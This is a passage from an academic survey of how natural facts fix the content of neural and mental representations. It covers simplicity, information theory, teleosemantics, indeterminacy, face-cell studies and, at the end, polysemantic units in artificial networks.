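David Lewis applied this kind of preference directly to thoughts. On his view, the best overall interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires determines the contents of their states. In a simplified version from Lewis (1983), *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, an interpretation gives a probability and a desirability score to each possible world (each complete way things could be). The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the person receives, they do what would best satisfy those desires given those beliefs.

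Suppose two worlds are alike in all the person's evidence and behaviour, but in one of them everything the person never observes is horrible. A sensible interpretation might give the ordinary world a probability of 0.09 and a score of 10, and the horrible world a probability of 0.01 and a score of −10. Together they have a probability of 0.1 and contribute 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the expected score. Swapping the two pairs of numbers gives a perverse interpretation, on which the person thinks the horrible world is more likely and prefers it. Both totals stay the same, so this interpretation predicts the same behaviour and fits just as well.

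Lewis's remedy is that some contents are more *eligible* than others because they involve more natural properties. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Greenness is less natural than these but more natural than "grueness". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

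Lewis applies this to a puzzle from Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added small numbers. They might have intended to "quadd", which gives the same answers for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number is above some limit. Their past answers are consistent with both intentions. Lewis replies that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", so they intend to add unless they do something special to intend otherwise.

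In the 1984 paper, which is about language, Lewis explains that less natural properties have longer definitions in terms of the most natural ones. Williams points out that eligibility is then a form of simplicity, because an interpretation is more eligible if it is shorter in a language whose basic predicates all stand for perfectly natural properties. Lewis needed the same language for his theory of laws of nature, which says that the laws are part of the simplest and most informative description of the world. Without this restriction on the language, we could invent a predicate F that applies to things only if all of physics is true, and then state the whole of physics as "something is F".

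Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, doubts that Lewis needed natural properties much. Lewis also required interpretations to be charitable, which means attributing beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with that person's life. We don't interpret someone who orders mushroom soup as wanting a saucer of mud, although mud is hardly less natural than soup. Schwarz suggests that charity might also exclude a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. The appeal to charity is plausible for people, but it doesn't help with a single cell, and a naturalistic theory would still have to explain what makes a belief or desire reasonable.

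### Ideas from computation, inference and compression

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) uses simplicity to answer the arguments about rocks and walls. On his account, a computational interpretation maps physical states onto the states of an abstract machine, and maps the machine's inputs onto things we could do to the physical system. The interpretation must also be correct about what would have happened with other inputs. Millhouse ranks rival interpretations by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

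Millhouse judges this length relative to the complexity of the machine (*Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, 2018). The object that stores its inputs therefore does badly on this measure, because its mapping has to include a description of the machine. Ordinary computers may be a counterexample. They keep moving data around, so the mapping from circuits to a program's memory can be complicated even when nobody doubts which program is running. Millhouse replies that such mappings are less complex than they seem. The issue matters for brains too, since a brain might represent dogs in a way that is hard to describe.

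Millhouse's criterion is about computation, and applying it to content takes an extra step. A program can write out the whole mapping onto an abstract machine's states, because those states are defined by their place in the machine. But a program can only name dogs, so a mapping onto dogs needs a language whose words already stand for things. Other replies to the triviality arguments are even harder to apply to content. According to *Computation in Context* (2024), a system computes only relative to a "labelling scheme" that the context makes salient. If content depended on such a scheme, it would depend on an interpreter, which the naturalist constraint forbids.

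In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) study beliefs and goals themselves, but in abstract machines, and they don't claim their assumptions are realistic for living things. Their *interpretation map* assigns each internal state a set of probabilities for what the outside world is like. When an input changes the internal state, the new probabilities must be the ones Bayes's theorem gives.

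Suppose a dog is either nearby throughout or not there at all. Each second there is an 80 percent chance of a bark if it is nearby and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. A machine has a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 for each bark and goes down by 1 for each silent second. If 0 maps onto a probability of 0.5 that the dog is nearby, then 1 must map onto

P(dog | bark) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

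By the same calculation, a count of 2 must map onto a probability of about 0.94. A silent second after one bark returns the counter to 0, and Bayes's theorem also returns the probability to 0.5, so the mapping is consistent. A mapping that gave 0.8 for 1 and 0.6 for 2 would be inconsistent. To attribute goals as well, Biehl and Virgo require the machine's actions to be the best ones given its beliefs.

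Consistency alone doesn't make the counter's states about dogs. We could replace "dog" with "burglar" throughout and the numbers would still be consistent, because Biehl and Virgo allow the machine's model to differ from its real environment. Every machine even has a consistent interpretation in which all its states have the same belief about something that doesn't affect its inputs. The consistency requirement is useful for excluding arbitrary sequences of beliefs, but something else, such as informational fit, has to connect the beliefs to the world.

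In *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, Martínez tries to explain why natural kinds make good contents. The *rate* of a signal is the number of bits available for it, and its *distortion* measures how much the receiver gets wrong. His model has two kinds of predator, each with five properties. For each kind, one property is present half the time, and each of the other four matches it 95 percent of the time.

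Describing all ten properties exactly would take about 4.3 bits on average. If only 2 bits are available, the best strategy is to use one bit for each kind. The sender transmits 1 if most of that kind's five properties are present, and the receiver assumes that all five are. With Martínez's numbers, the receiver gets only about 4 percent of the properties wrong. Bits beyond the second reduce the errors much more slowly, and Martínez calls a point like this one, at 2 bits, a *sweet spot*.

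On his theory, a signal is a representation if it is part of a nearly optimal strategy at a sweet spot. This mainly answers the status question, but it also bears on content, because the best strategy groups the properties by kind. Lewis's preference for natural contents would then have a basis in information theory, at least in worlds where properties come in clusters. The result also depends on what the animal needs to know, since there is no sweet spot if only one property matters to it. An animal with a single fixed response to flies might therefore represent nothing, which would surprise most teleosemantic theorists.

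### Simple in which language?

"Dog" beat "dog or fox" over 100 occasions partly because "dog" was one word. Suppose another language has a word, "dax", for anything that is a dog or a fox, but no word for dogs alone. "Dax" takes 8 bits and leaves 32.8 bits unexplained, for a total of 40.8. To say "dog" in this language we need "dax and not fox", which takes 32 bits, for a total of 69.4. The facts about the cell are the same, but the rule now selects dogs-or-foxes.

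Changing the programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This constant matters little when we compare very long mappings, such as a mapping that contains a whole computer with one that doesn't. But "dog" and "dog or fox" differed by only 16 bits, and a translation program could easily be longer than that.

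Lewis chose a language whose basic terms name perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, but "dog" would have an enormously long definition in those terms. Williams admits to having no clue what such a definition would look like even for shoes or string. We have little reason to expect that the contents we want would have the shortest definitions.

He considers three ways to change the proposal:

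- Biological and geological properties could also count as perfectly natural. Dogs might then have a short definition, but we would need a reason not to add psychological properties, or even reference itself, to the list.
- We could say that some properties are more natural than others without defining this in terms of length. But a mapping assigns contents to many states, and comparisons for single states may not add up to an overall ranking. With three states, mapping A could be better than B for two of them, B better than C for two, and C better than A for two.
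- We could measure simplicity in English. French speakers might apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", and yet the theory would tend to give "vert" the meaning of "green". An animal's categories could differ from ours by much more.

Another option is to measure how simple a code is for the brain that uses it. *The information-processing perspective on representation* (Martínez 2025) treats the complexity of the mechanisms that produce and read signals as a third quantity to keep low, alongside rate and distortion. Martínez describes experiments in which researchers could decode colours better from the primary visual cortex than from V4, but similar colours produced similar responses only in V4. The researchers took V4 to reflect colour as people perceive it, so they preferred its simpler mapping to the better fit in the primary visual cortex.

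This kind of simplicity is a fact about the brain, so it meets the naturalist constraint. It can help us choose between two brain areas as the vehicle for a given content, but not between "dog" and "dog or fox" as the content of one cell, because the same mechanisms produce and respond to the cell's firing whichever content it has.

### How much fit is a bit of length worth?

The rule gives equal weight to each bit needed to describe the mapping and each bit needed to describe the firing it leaves unexplained. This makes sense for someone who wants to predict the cell's firing. If a mapping L bits long starts with a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, the mapping with the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the data. The initial preference for simple mappings then matters less as the data accumulate.

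In the example, "dog or fox" saves about 0.045 bits per occasion compared with "dog" but takes 16 more bits to write, so the rule prefers it after about 350 occasions. What the cell represents can't depend on how long researchers watch it, even though they can reasonably change their minds when they have more data. We could count all the occasions in the animal's life, or in its species' history, but then there would be so many that 16 bits would hardly matter. The rule would mostly select the content with the highest mutual information, even when that content is too specific. At 8 bits a word, and on the earlier figures for dogs close by in good light, it would prefer "dog and near and bright" to "dog" after about 540 occasions.

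Lewis also trades off eligibility against fit and says that "the terms of trade are vague". He accepts that this leaves some reference moderately indeterminate. A sweet spot can reduce the vagueness. In Martínez's model, the second bit removes far more error than the third, so a wide range of exchange rates leads to the same 2-bit strategy. But whether there are sweet spots, and where they are, depends on how we measure error. Martínez concedes that any system is efficient by some measure if we can choose the measure freely, and he relies on natural selection or learning to determine which measure applies.

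For Usher's danger state, "predator" takes 8 bits to specify but explains only 4.8 bits of the state's activity over 100 occasions, so the rule ranks it below no mapping at all. "Rustling grass" takes 16 bits but explains 44.6, so it ranks much higher. We could instead weight errors by how much they harm the animal, with 50 units for missing a predator and 1 for a false alarm. "Predator" would then be a good candidate, but only because we had already used the animal's needs to decide that the state should be right about predators.

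### One dog, many images

Simplicity seems well suited to the distality problem. A dog can produce a huge variety of images on the retina, and "dog" is much shorter than a list of them. Cao's appeal to perceptual invariance leaves open the possibility that the content is the whole list, but a preference for short mappings gives us a reason to reject that possibility.

Suppose the cell responds to 200 types of image and each takes 10 bits to describe, so the full list takes 2,000 bits. Suppose the list also fits the cell as well as the dog-shaped outline did in the earlier example, leaving 20.4 bits unexplained per 100 occasions, compared with 37.4 for "dog". Over 100 occasions, "dog" has the smaller total, 45.4 bits compared with about 2,020. But the list leaves 0.17 fewer bits unexplained on each occasion, so the totals become equal after about 12,000 occasions. An animal with about 300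 such occasions a day would reach that number in about six weeks.

The images may also have a much shorter description. "Image typical of dogs" takes 32 bits in the toy language and would be preferred to "dog" after only about 140 occasions if it fitted as well as the outline. The images and the dogs don't always occur together, and the images usually fit better. If they did always occur together, "dog" would be preferred however long we watched, because it would fit equally well and be shorter. Simplicity also doesn't favour "dog" over an earlier cause with an equally short name, so there we have to rely on the weaker fit of earlier causes.

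Martínez offers another reason to expect distal contents. He says that errors double if the sender in his model relies on one of the four matching properties instead of the majority, although on the probabilities he gives they rise from about 4 to 7 percent. A signal that combines many cues therefore tells the receiver more about the predator. But errors in the model are already defined as errors about the predator's properties. If they were defined as errors about retinal images, the best strategy would be to let the receiver reconstruct the images. The model explains why an animal that needs to know about dogs should combine many views of them, but it doesn't explain why the animal needs to know about dogs.

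### Part of content, or a guide to it?

Lewis held that simplicity is part of what makes a content the right one. In his view, to have a content is to be assigned it by an interpretation that scores well, and naturalness is part of the score. In the 1983 paper he rejects the idea that people just happen to think about fairly natural properties, and the idea that interpreters merely assume they do. Williams notes that this kind of view has the advantage of explaining why theorists find the correct interpretation by looking for the best one, since the correct one is by definition the best.

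Schwarz objects to a similar proposal about the meanings of words, which stipulates that the correct assignment is the most natural one. He asks why we shouldn't choose the second most natural instead, or the least. He also worries about secret meanings. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If the most natural meaning were always correct, the word might mean only members of the administration without anyone knowing it. Similarly, a preference for simpler mappings could count an animal's responses to foxes as mistakes even if it had every reason to treat dogs and foxes alike.

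On the alternative view, simplicity is only a guide. Simple mappings often predict new observations better, so a neuroscientist with limited recordings has good reason to prefer them. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that simplicity doesn't guarantee better prediction, because simplicity is a matter of form and successful prediction is a matter of function. A theorist who takes this view also has to say what simplicity is a guide to. They could answer with function, or with informational fit among candidates that function has narrowed down, as Heemskerk does.

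Whether simplicity helps fix content or is only evidence about it may differ from case to case. A theory of content has to exclude lists of exceptions and contents that change in the year 2100, and looking at more of the cell's past won't exclude them. Functional theories exclude them, but only because we already think that "dog" explains the animal's past success better than "dog until the year 2100, and cat after that". So some preference for simplicity seems to help fix content, even if it enters through the idea of a good explanation. But simplicity is at most evidence about content in cases like the choice between "dog" and "dog or fox", which changed with the vocabulary and the number of occasions.

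## Properties that always occur together

In Fodor's frog example, flies are the only small, dark, moving things around. If they are also the only food, then "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" apply on exactly the same occasions. A preference for simpler mappings could count against "small, dark, moving thing", but only if the language has no single word for such things. The preference provides no way to choose between "fly" and "food".

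More recordings from the same pond would not help to decide between the three candidates. Measures of informational fit depend only on how often the signal occurs with and without each candidate, and these counts would remain the same for all three.

Natural selection is no better at determining which of the co-occurring properties a signal represents, even though it depends on which signals did the animal good. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, explains why, using an imaginary creature called Democritus. Democritus has a detector that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and Democritus then grabs and eats it. Most of these things are peaches, and the detector spread through the population because peaches are nourishing.

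Suppose an ancestor of Democritus found 10 orange, round things. Eight were sound peaches, worth 10 units of energy each. The other two were a rotten peach and a gourd, and eating either cost 4 units. We can describe the detector in at least three ways.

| What the detector indicates | Hits | Average value of a hit | False alarms | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange, round thing | 10 | 7.2 | 0 | 72 |
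| peach | 9 | 8.4 | 1 | 72 |
| sound peach | 8 | 10 | 2 | 72 |

The total is always 72, because the descriptions differ only in which of the same ten meals they count as hits and which as false alarms. Selection favoured the detector because of the total, so the history of selection fits all three descriptions. This doesn't require the properties to coincide perfectly, as they do in the frog's pond. Martínez calls contents near the top of such a table *low*, because they are easy to detect, and those near the bottom *high*, because they are closer to what benefits the animal.

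### Three kinds of tie

Candidates can tie because they are related in different ways:

- *General against specific.* "Insect", "fly" and "healthy fly" can all apply to the same thing, and each is narrower than the one before.
- *Near against far.* The fly, the light it reflects and the image on the frog's retina are links in one causal chain.
- *Different properties of the same thing.* A single fly is small, dark and nutritious, and none of these properties is a narrower version of another.

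In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls ties between near and far causes *horizontal* and all other ties *vertical*. The distinction is useful because a rule that excludes retinal images doesn't help us decide between "fly" and "food", which are equally far from the frog.

Combining all the candidates, so that the frog's signal means "small, dark, nutritious, healthy, moving fly", would avoid choosing between them, but the signal would then be false if even one of these properties were missing, and no scientist describes frogs this way. A theory needs to assign plausible contents as well as definite ones. Artiga borrows Neander's example of a theory that makes every mental state mean "today is Tuesday", which would also give each state a single content.

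### What the consumer needs

Artiga's main example is a set of neurons that dragonflies use to catch prey. These *target-selective descending neurons* fire only when a small target, about 1 to 2 degrees across, moves through the right part of the visual field in the right direction. When they fire, the dragonfly quickly changes course, and it catches its prey about 95 percent of the time. Suppose for now that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes.

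On Millikan's theory, the content of the firing depends on what the consumer, here the motor system, needed in order to succeed. Artiga accepts that this excludes patterns of light on the retina and so settles the choice between near and far causes. But the motor system succeeded because the target was a mosquito, was nutritious and was small enough to catch, and an explanation of past successes could include any of these properties. It could also include the fact that the mosquito wasn't poisonous. We could perhaps treat poison as something that might have interfered, and leave it out as we leave out gravity, but the other properties are ordinary causes of success.

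Millikan responded to the case of the infected fly by saying that the frog's visual system has no access to signs of infection. Neander raised the case of male hoverflies, which chase females when a shadow of a certain shape and speed crosses the retina. A chase leads to offspring only if the female is fertile, so Neander argued that Millikan's theory makes the content "fertile female". Millikan similarly replied that the male encounters no information about fertility.

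Martínez disputes this. Suppose we check a male's detector at 1,000 moments. A female is in view at 25 of them, and 20 of these females are fertile. The detector fires for 16 of the 20 fertile females, for 4 of the 5 others and on 10 occasions with no female. Then

P(firing | fertile female) = 16/20 = 0.8

P(firing) = 30/1,000 = 0.03

A fertile female makes the detector far more likely to fire, so the detector carries information about fertile females in the weak sense of raising probabilities, even though it can't distinguish them from infertile ones.

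Millikan excludes fertility because the proportion of females that are fertile is 0.8 whether or not the detector fires. But Martínez points out that we could equally well compare all hoverflies. If males are in view at another 25 moments and the detector fires at 5 of them, firing raises the probability that a hoverfly is a fertile female from 20/50 (0.4) to 16/25 (0.64). He sees no principled reason to prefer Millikan's comparison.

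One possible reason to prefer "female" to "fertile female" as the content is that the first screens off the second. Once we know whether a female is present, her fertility makes no further difference to the firing, but when no fertile female is present, it still matters whether an infertile one is. By the same test, however, the shadow on the retina screens off the female. Even if we exclude the shadow because of what the consumer needs, the test would still favour "thing of a certain size and speed" over "female". The test therefore favours low-level contents, which Millikan wanted to avoid, and it gives no result when the properties coincide perfectly.

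According to Martínez, Millikan suggested to him that she might accept "fertile female" without having to accept "fertile female that won't be eaten before she reproduces". He answers that the detector also carries information about whether the female will survive to reproduce, as long as the number of predators stays roughly the same.

### Contents built from clusters

Martínez thinks that trying to choose one property from the range is a mistake. Selection could favour Democritus's detector only because easily detected properties kept occurring together with useful ones, and something in the environment kept them together. He proposes to build the content from these facts, in three steps:

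1. Start with some of the properties that explain why selection favoured the detector, such as being orange and round and being nutritious.
2. Find the mechanism that keeps these properties occurring together.
3. Add every other property that the same mechanism keeps together with them.

In Democritus's case the mechanism is probably the reproduction of peaches. Reproduction also maintains a certain kind of DNA and many other properties, and we call the whole set a peach. We would usually have reached the same set if we had started with different properties from the range. If a researcher shows Democritus a cardboard orange, the detector switches on in error.

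The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds as *homeostatic property clusters*, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together, either because some promote the others or because an underlying process maintains them all. Boyd's account lets scientists decide which clusters are important for their purposes, but a naturalistic theory of content can't rely on such judgements. Martínez replaces them with the causal condition that the clustering must help explain why selection favoured the detector.

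The second step needs a limit. If the whole Earth were one self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis holds, that system would also keep peach properties together, and the content would include the planet's iron core. Martínez therefore uses the most specialised mechanism, the one whose cluster lies inside the cluster of every other mechanism that would keep those peach properties together. He admits that there may not always be a most specialised mechanism.

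Artiga has two objections. The first is that patterns of light also occur together with peaches and help explain why selection favoured the detector, so the cluster might include them. The content would then be a strange mixture of fruit and light. Martínez's recipe covers only properties found around the animal, which seems to exclude activity in the retina but doesn't obviously exclude light on its way to the eye.

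The other objection is that not everything an animal can represent is a cluster. Redness is a single property, and gold may not be a homeostatic cluster either. Either the theory implies that animals can't represent such things, or it covers only some representations and we need a different theory for the rest. Martínez can accept that his theory covers only some representations, since he offers only a sufficient condition for having a content, but it then settles fewer ties.

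### The property that explains the others

Artiga's own theory combines Millikan's idea of a consumer with Martínez's interest in why properties occur together. It first uses the consumer to list candidate contents, which rules out patterns of light. The content is whichever property on the list best explains why the others tend to occur with it.

To compare explanations, we ask which other properties on the list each property helps to explain. The one that helps to explain the most others has the widest *scope*. For example, cystic fibrosis explains both lung inflammation and infertility, while neither of these explains the other or the disease.

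For a dragonfly that eats only mosquitoes, the list might contain "mosquito", "small", "flying", "nutritious" and "not poisonous". Being a mosquito explains the other four, because the way mosquitoes develop gives them wings, a small body and so on. Being small doesn't explain being nutritious, and being nutritious doesn't explain flying. Artiga grants that wings help explain why mosquitoes exist, but "mosquito" still has by far the widest explanatory scope. Being a bug explains less, because many bugs have no wings.

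The theory also works where it is doubtful that the properties form a cluster. Honeybees collect water and cool their nests by letting it evaporate. Being H₂O explains why water is liquid, evaporates and cools the nest, so the bee's state represents water, whether or not water is a homeostatic cluster. If redness is the only property that the consumer needed, no other property is a candidate and the content is "red".

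Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito doesn't explain why something is an aphid, so no single property explains all the others. Artiga concludes that the content is "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", with more insects added as needed, and that "bug" is a good approximation.

Artiga's theory may not have even this result. Millikan's explanations are supposed to include conditions shared by as many past successes as possible. If dragonflies ate many kinds of insect, their meals were all small, flying and nutritious, but not all mosquitoes. "Mosquito" might then not be on the list, and nothing on the list would explain the other properties. Artiga says that the content is then the whole list, which is the kind of combined content he set out to avoid.

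### Pulling the properties apart

An experimenter can create cases that don't occur in the pond. Suppose a frog gets 40 trials, 10 each with a moving fly, a moving dark pellet, a motionless fly and nothing, and its signal occurs on all the trials with movement and no others. The signal then shares 1 bit of information with "small, dark, moving thing". It shares 0 bits with "fly" because it occurs on half of the trials with a fly and half of the trials without one.

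This result settles what triggers the signal, but the experimenter chose the trials. Without the pellets and the motionless flies, the two candidates would again fit the signal equally well. If laboratory statistics determined content, researchers could change what a frog's signal means by changing the stimuli. Neander and Millikan can also agree about the result of every trial but interpret it differently. For Neander, the experiment shows what the visual system has the function of responding to, while for Millikan it shows which things the frog mistakes for food.

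Another way to test what a signal means is to consider what the animal learns. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) develops an argument of this kind from Dretske. Suppose a frog dislikes swallowing pellets and learns to ignore any small, dark, moving thing that follows the pop of a BB gun. If its signal meant "small, dark, moving thing", the frog would be learning to miss the things the signal is about. It seems better to say that the frog is getting better at recognising food, and that the signal meant something like "food" or "fly" all along.

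Bergman mentions the philosopher Peter Schulte's reply that learning might change the signal's content instead of revealing it. The argument from learning also doesn't apply to real frogs, which can barely learn to tell prey from other things.

### Accepting several contents

Bergman thinks we should stop looking for a single correct content for states like the frog's. On his view, which he calls *indeterminacy realism*, some states really have several contents, and a theory that assigns only one leaves something out. His argument is that philosophers disagree both about what the right content of the frog's signal is and about how to reach it. Some want contents to make sense of the frog's behaviour, which favours "food", and others want them to reflect what the frog can discriminate, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". According to Bergman, each side has found a real property of the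 signal, and they disagree only about which to call its content.

The disagreement is weak evidence by itself, since philosophers also disagree about questions that have answers. It could equally suggest that there are no facts about the frog's content. The case of Democritus is a better argument for this view, because the table of ten meals contains everything about the detector's successes and failures, and it is hard to think of a further fact that would make one of the rows correct.

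Bergman argues that the view doesn't apply to human beliefs, which seem to have definite contents and would otherwise count against it. A person can come to believe that there is a fly in the room by seeing it, hearing it or being told, so the belief has no single trigger that could be its low content. They might use the belief to decide whether to open a window, cover the food or fetch a newspaper, so there is no single behaviour whose success could give it a high content. All these uses normally require that there is a fly in the room.

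In a second paper, Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, asks how much indeterminacy is tolerable. He calls the set of contents that a theory assigns to a state its *indeterminacy profile*, and he proposes two tests for a theory that assigns such profiles:

- *Theoretical adequacy.* Contents must still do their job. They have to set a standard for error, make sense of behaviour and be things that the state carries information about.
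- *Extensional adequacy.* The theory must account for the contents that people actually attribute.

Bergman thinks that a profile can do better than a single content on both tests. He suggests scoring each content by how well the state indicates it and how well that content explains the behaviour. If the content of Democritus's detector is that something is orange and round, the detector is right 10 times out of 10, and the average benefit of being right is 7.2 units. If the content is that something is a sound peach, it is right 8 times out of 10, and the benefit is 10 units. A researcher who studies how the detector works will prefer the first content, and one who studies how Democritus survives will prefer the second. A theory that includes both can explain why the two researchers disagree.

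The main drawback is that error becomes relative. When a pellet triggers the frog's signal, the signal is wrong about food and right about small, dark, moving things, and there is no further question of whether it is simply wrong. However, we usually think of truth as all or nothing. Bergman suggests that correctness in a signal might differ from truth, but he admits that he would then have to explain how we manage to call representations true. The simple version of teleosemantics he uses also puts "retinal image" in the frog's profile, which almost nobody finds plausible. He leaves open whether to accept this or adopt a stricter theory.

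He has also given up an earlier argument. In 2021 he compared indeterminate signals to vague words such as "tall", which are useful even though nothing determines exactly where they apply. By 2024 he thought vagueness was probably different from this kind of indeterminacy. Each content is either in an indeterminacy profile or not, whereas the range of heights that could count as tall has no sharp boundary.

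### Choosing a content for convenience

Egan also denies that natural facts determine a single content for the frog's signal, but she doesn't conclude that the signal has several. She calls it "something of a fool's errand" to look for the correct content among "fly", "food", "small dark moving thing" and other candidates. In her view, the scientific theory proper describes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, how the mechanism computes it and what its states covary with in the normal environment. She considers contents only a *gloss* that scientists add for their readers.

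In one of Egan's examples, creatures on two planets have physically identical visual mechanisms. On Earth, the mechanism's states covary with the edges of objects. On the other planet, light behaves differently, so the same states covary with shadows, which helps the creatures there to see. The author of a textbook for both planets could take the mechanism to represent "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Egan thinks this content would be just as respectable as "edge", and that readers on Earth would merely find the book harder to use.

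Heemskerk gives a more realistic example in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, his reply to Egan. Activity in part of the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps people recognise faces, covaries with faces, with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line, which researchers sometimes use as a stimulus. On Egan's view, these give three equally accurate descriptions of what the activity represents, and a scientist who writes that it represents faces has chosen the one that readers will find most natural.

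### What face cells respond to

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for including content in the theory proper. Scientists must use content to tell one kind of state from another, and a natural relation, rather than the scientists' convenience, must determine that content. He argues that a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both conditions.

Chang and Tsao hand-marked landmarks, such as the outline of the face and the positions of the eyes, on photographs of 200 human faces. They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the combinations of measurements that vary most, and kept 25 dimensions of *shape*. The first of these combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions described *appearance*, meaning the differences that remain when faces have the same shape. *Convolutional neural networks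 explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, a later study that used a similar method, describes obtaining the appearance dimensions by distorting every photograph until its landmarks are in the average positions and then analysing the resulting images.

Software generated new faces by choosing a random value on each of the 50 dimensions, and the researchers recorded how cells responded to them. Shape and appearance varied independently in these faces, whereas real faces may combine certain shapes with certain complexions. The researchers could therefore separate two properties that might otherwise have fit the cells' responses equally well. Each cell responded to about 6 of the 50 dimensions on average. Cells in the middle face areas responded mostly to shape, and cells in a more forward area, called AM, responded mostly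 to appearance, with some exceptions in both.

*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the rule that relates a face to a cell's response:

r = c · f + c₀

Here f is the list of the face's 50 values, c is a list of 50 weights called the cell's *preferred axis*, and c₀ is a constant. The dot means we multiply each value by its weight and add the results. Suppose faces had only two dimensions, one for shape and one for appearance. A cell with weights (3, 0) would respond to a face with values (2, 1) at 6 above the constant, since 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. It would respond the same way to a face with values (2, −4), because it ignores appearance. A cell with weights (0, 3) would ignore shape instead.

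Chang and Tsao also worked backwards very accurately from recordings to the faces the monkeys had seen. They concluded that about 200 cells are enough to identify any human face.

Heemskerk argues from this study that the two kinds of cell can't be distinguished by the function they compute, because both compute a dot product, and that the researchers distinguished them by what they encode. Location doesn't distinguish them either, since both areas contain some cells of each kind.

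Egan could answer that multiplying by (3, 0) and multiplying by (0, 3) are different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle makes one cell's weights (3, 0) and another's (0, 3), and that we can explain the weights only by which features of faces the cells respond to. This is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what states covary with. Heemskerk needs to show that scientists rely on something more selective than covariation.

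He finds it in two limits that his maxMI theory also sets: what the senses can detect, and what later parts of the brain can use, or *decode*. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals treat any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher could read the colour from the neuron, but the animal couldn't. Heemskerk thinks these limits exclude most things that merely covary with a cell's activity. If a content falls within the limits, changing it would change either what the system can do or how it does it.

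In the face study, though, the evidence for decoding is incomplete. The researchers reconstructed the faces themselves and only proposed that the monkey's brain reads the cells in the same way, which Heemskerk acknowledges needs further testing. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) argue that the study doesn't justify the claim to have cracked the code for recognising individual faces. They also describe the rival theory that the study argued against as a straw man. In that theory, a single neuron fires for a single face.

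Later recordings complicate the idea that each cell has one preferred axis. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, the axis that best describes a cell's responses to faces is unrelated to the one that best describes its responses to other objects. When a face appears, the cell first responds along the object axis, which is suited to detecting faces, and after about 100 milliseconds it switches to an axis that distinguishes between faces. If the weights determine what a cell represents, its content would have to change during its response to a single face.

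Even if the brain does decode shape as Chang and Tsao propose, the content could still be either the shape of the face or the shape of its image on the retina. The monkeys were looking at pictures on a screen, and the numbers that describe the shape of a face in the picture also describe the retinal image, apart from its size and position. Any cell that encodes one therefore encodes the other, and the same is true of decoding. Heemskerk takes the content to be the shape outside the animal, because recognising faces is an ability to deal with things in the world. This is a good reason, but it comes from the choice of which ability to explain, and Egan agrees that this choice guides scientists when they assign contents.

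Heemskerk accepts that any talk of these cells as representing faces is a gloss, because Chang and Tsao gave "shape" a precise technical definition but did not define "face". He establishes that some contents are much less arbitrary than "face", and that researchers can be wrong about them in ways that experiments could reveal. This does not show that nature determines a single content.

He thinks a content needs to be only as definite as other things that scientists test. Heemskerk's maxMI theory would give the frog's signal a content profile that includes "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing", provided that all three were among the candidates. A content profile is stricter than Bergman's indeterminacy profile because it includes only candidates that tie exactly for the most mutual information. If the 10 orange, round things turned up over 100 occasions, they would share 0.469 bits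 with Democritus's detector, and peaches would share 0.390 bits. A single gourd would therefore remove "peach" from the content profile, but Bergman could keep it.

### Can scientists find vehicles without contents?

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan treats vehicles, the physical states that do the representing, as real parts of the brain, and only their contents as matters of convenience. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that this realism about vehicles doesn't fit with her view of content. The brain is full of signals, and nothing marks some of them as vehicles. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with something they take to be its content, such as the appearance of a cue or a feature of a stimulus. If so, they can't identify the vehicles first and add the contents afterwards.

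In her most recent statement on the subject, *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to look for an experimental variable of this kind to identify a vehicle. This is consistent with her view of content, because researchers can find that a signal correlates with a cue without claiming that it represents the cue. The same signal will also correlate with the light from the cue and with whatever the animal has learned to expect after it. Researchers can use any of these three correlations to find the signal, so finding it doesn't commit them to a particular one of the three as its content.

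## Units that respond to unrelated things

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The unit is part of InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. A unit, or artificial neuron, combines its inputs into a single number, and a high number is equivalent to a cell firing. Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds strongly to several unrelated things.

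Units that respond to unrelated things are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

The cat-and-car unit raises a different difficulty from the frog's signal. The frog's signal could represent flies or food, and nothing in the pond separates the two because a fly is also food. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, so we can easily find out that the unit responds to each of them, but it is still hard to say what the unit represents.

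### Looking for a shared property

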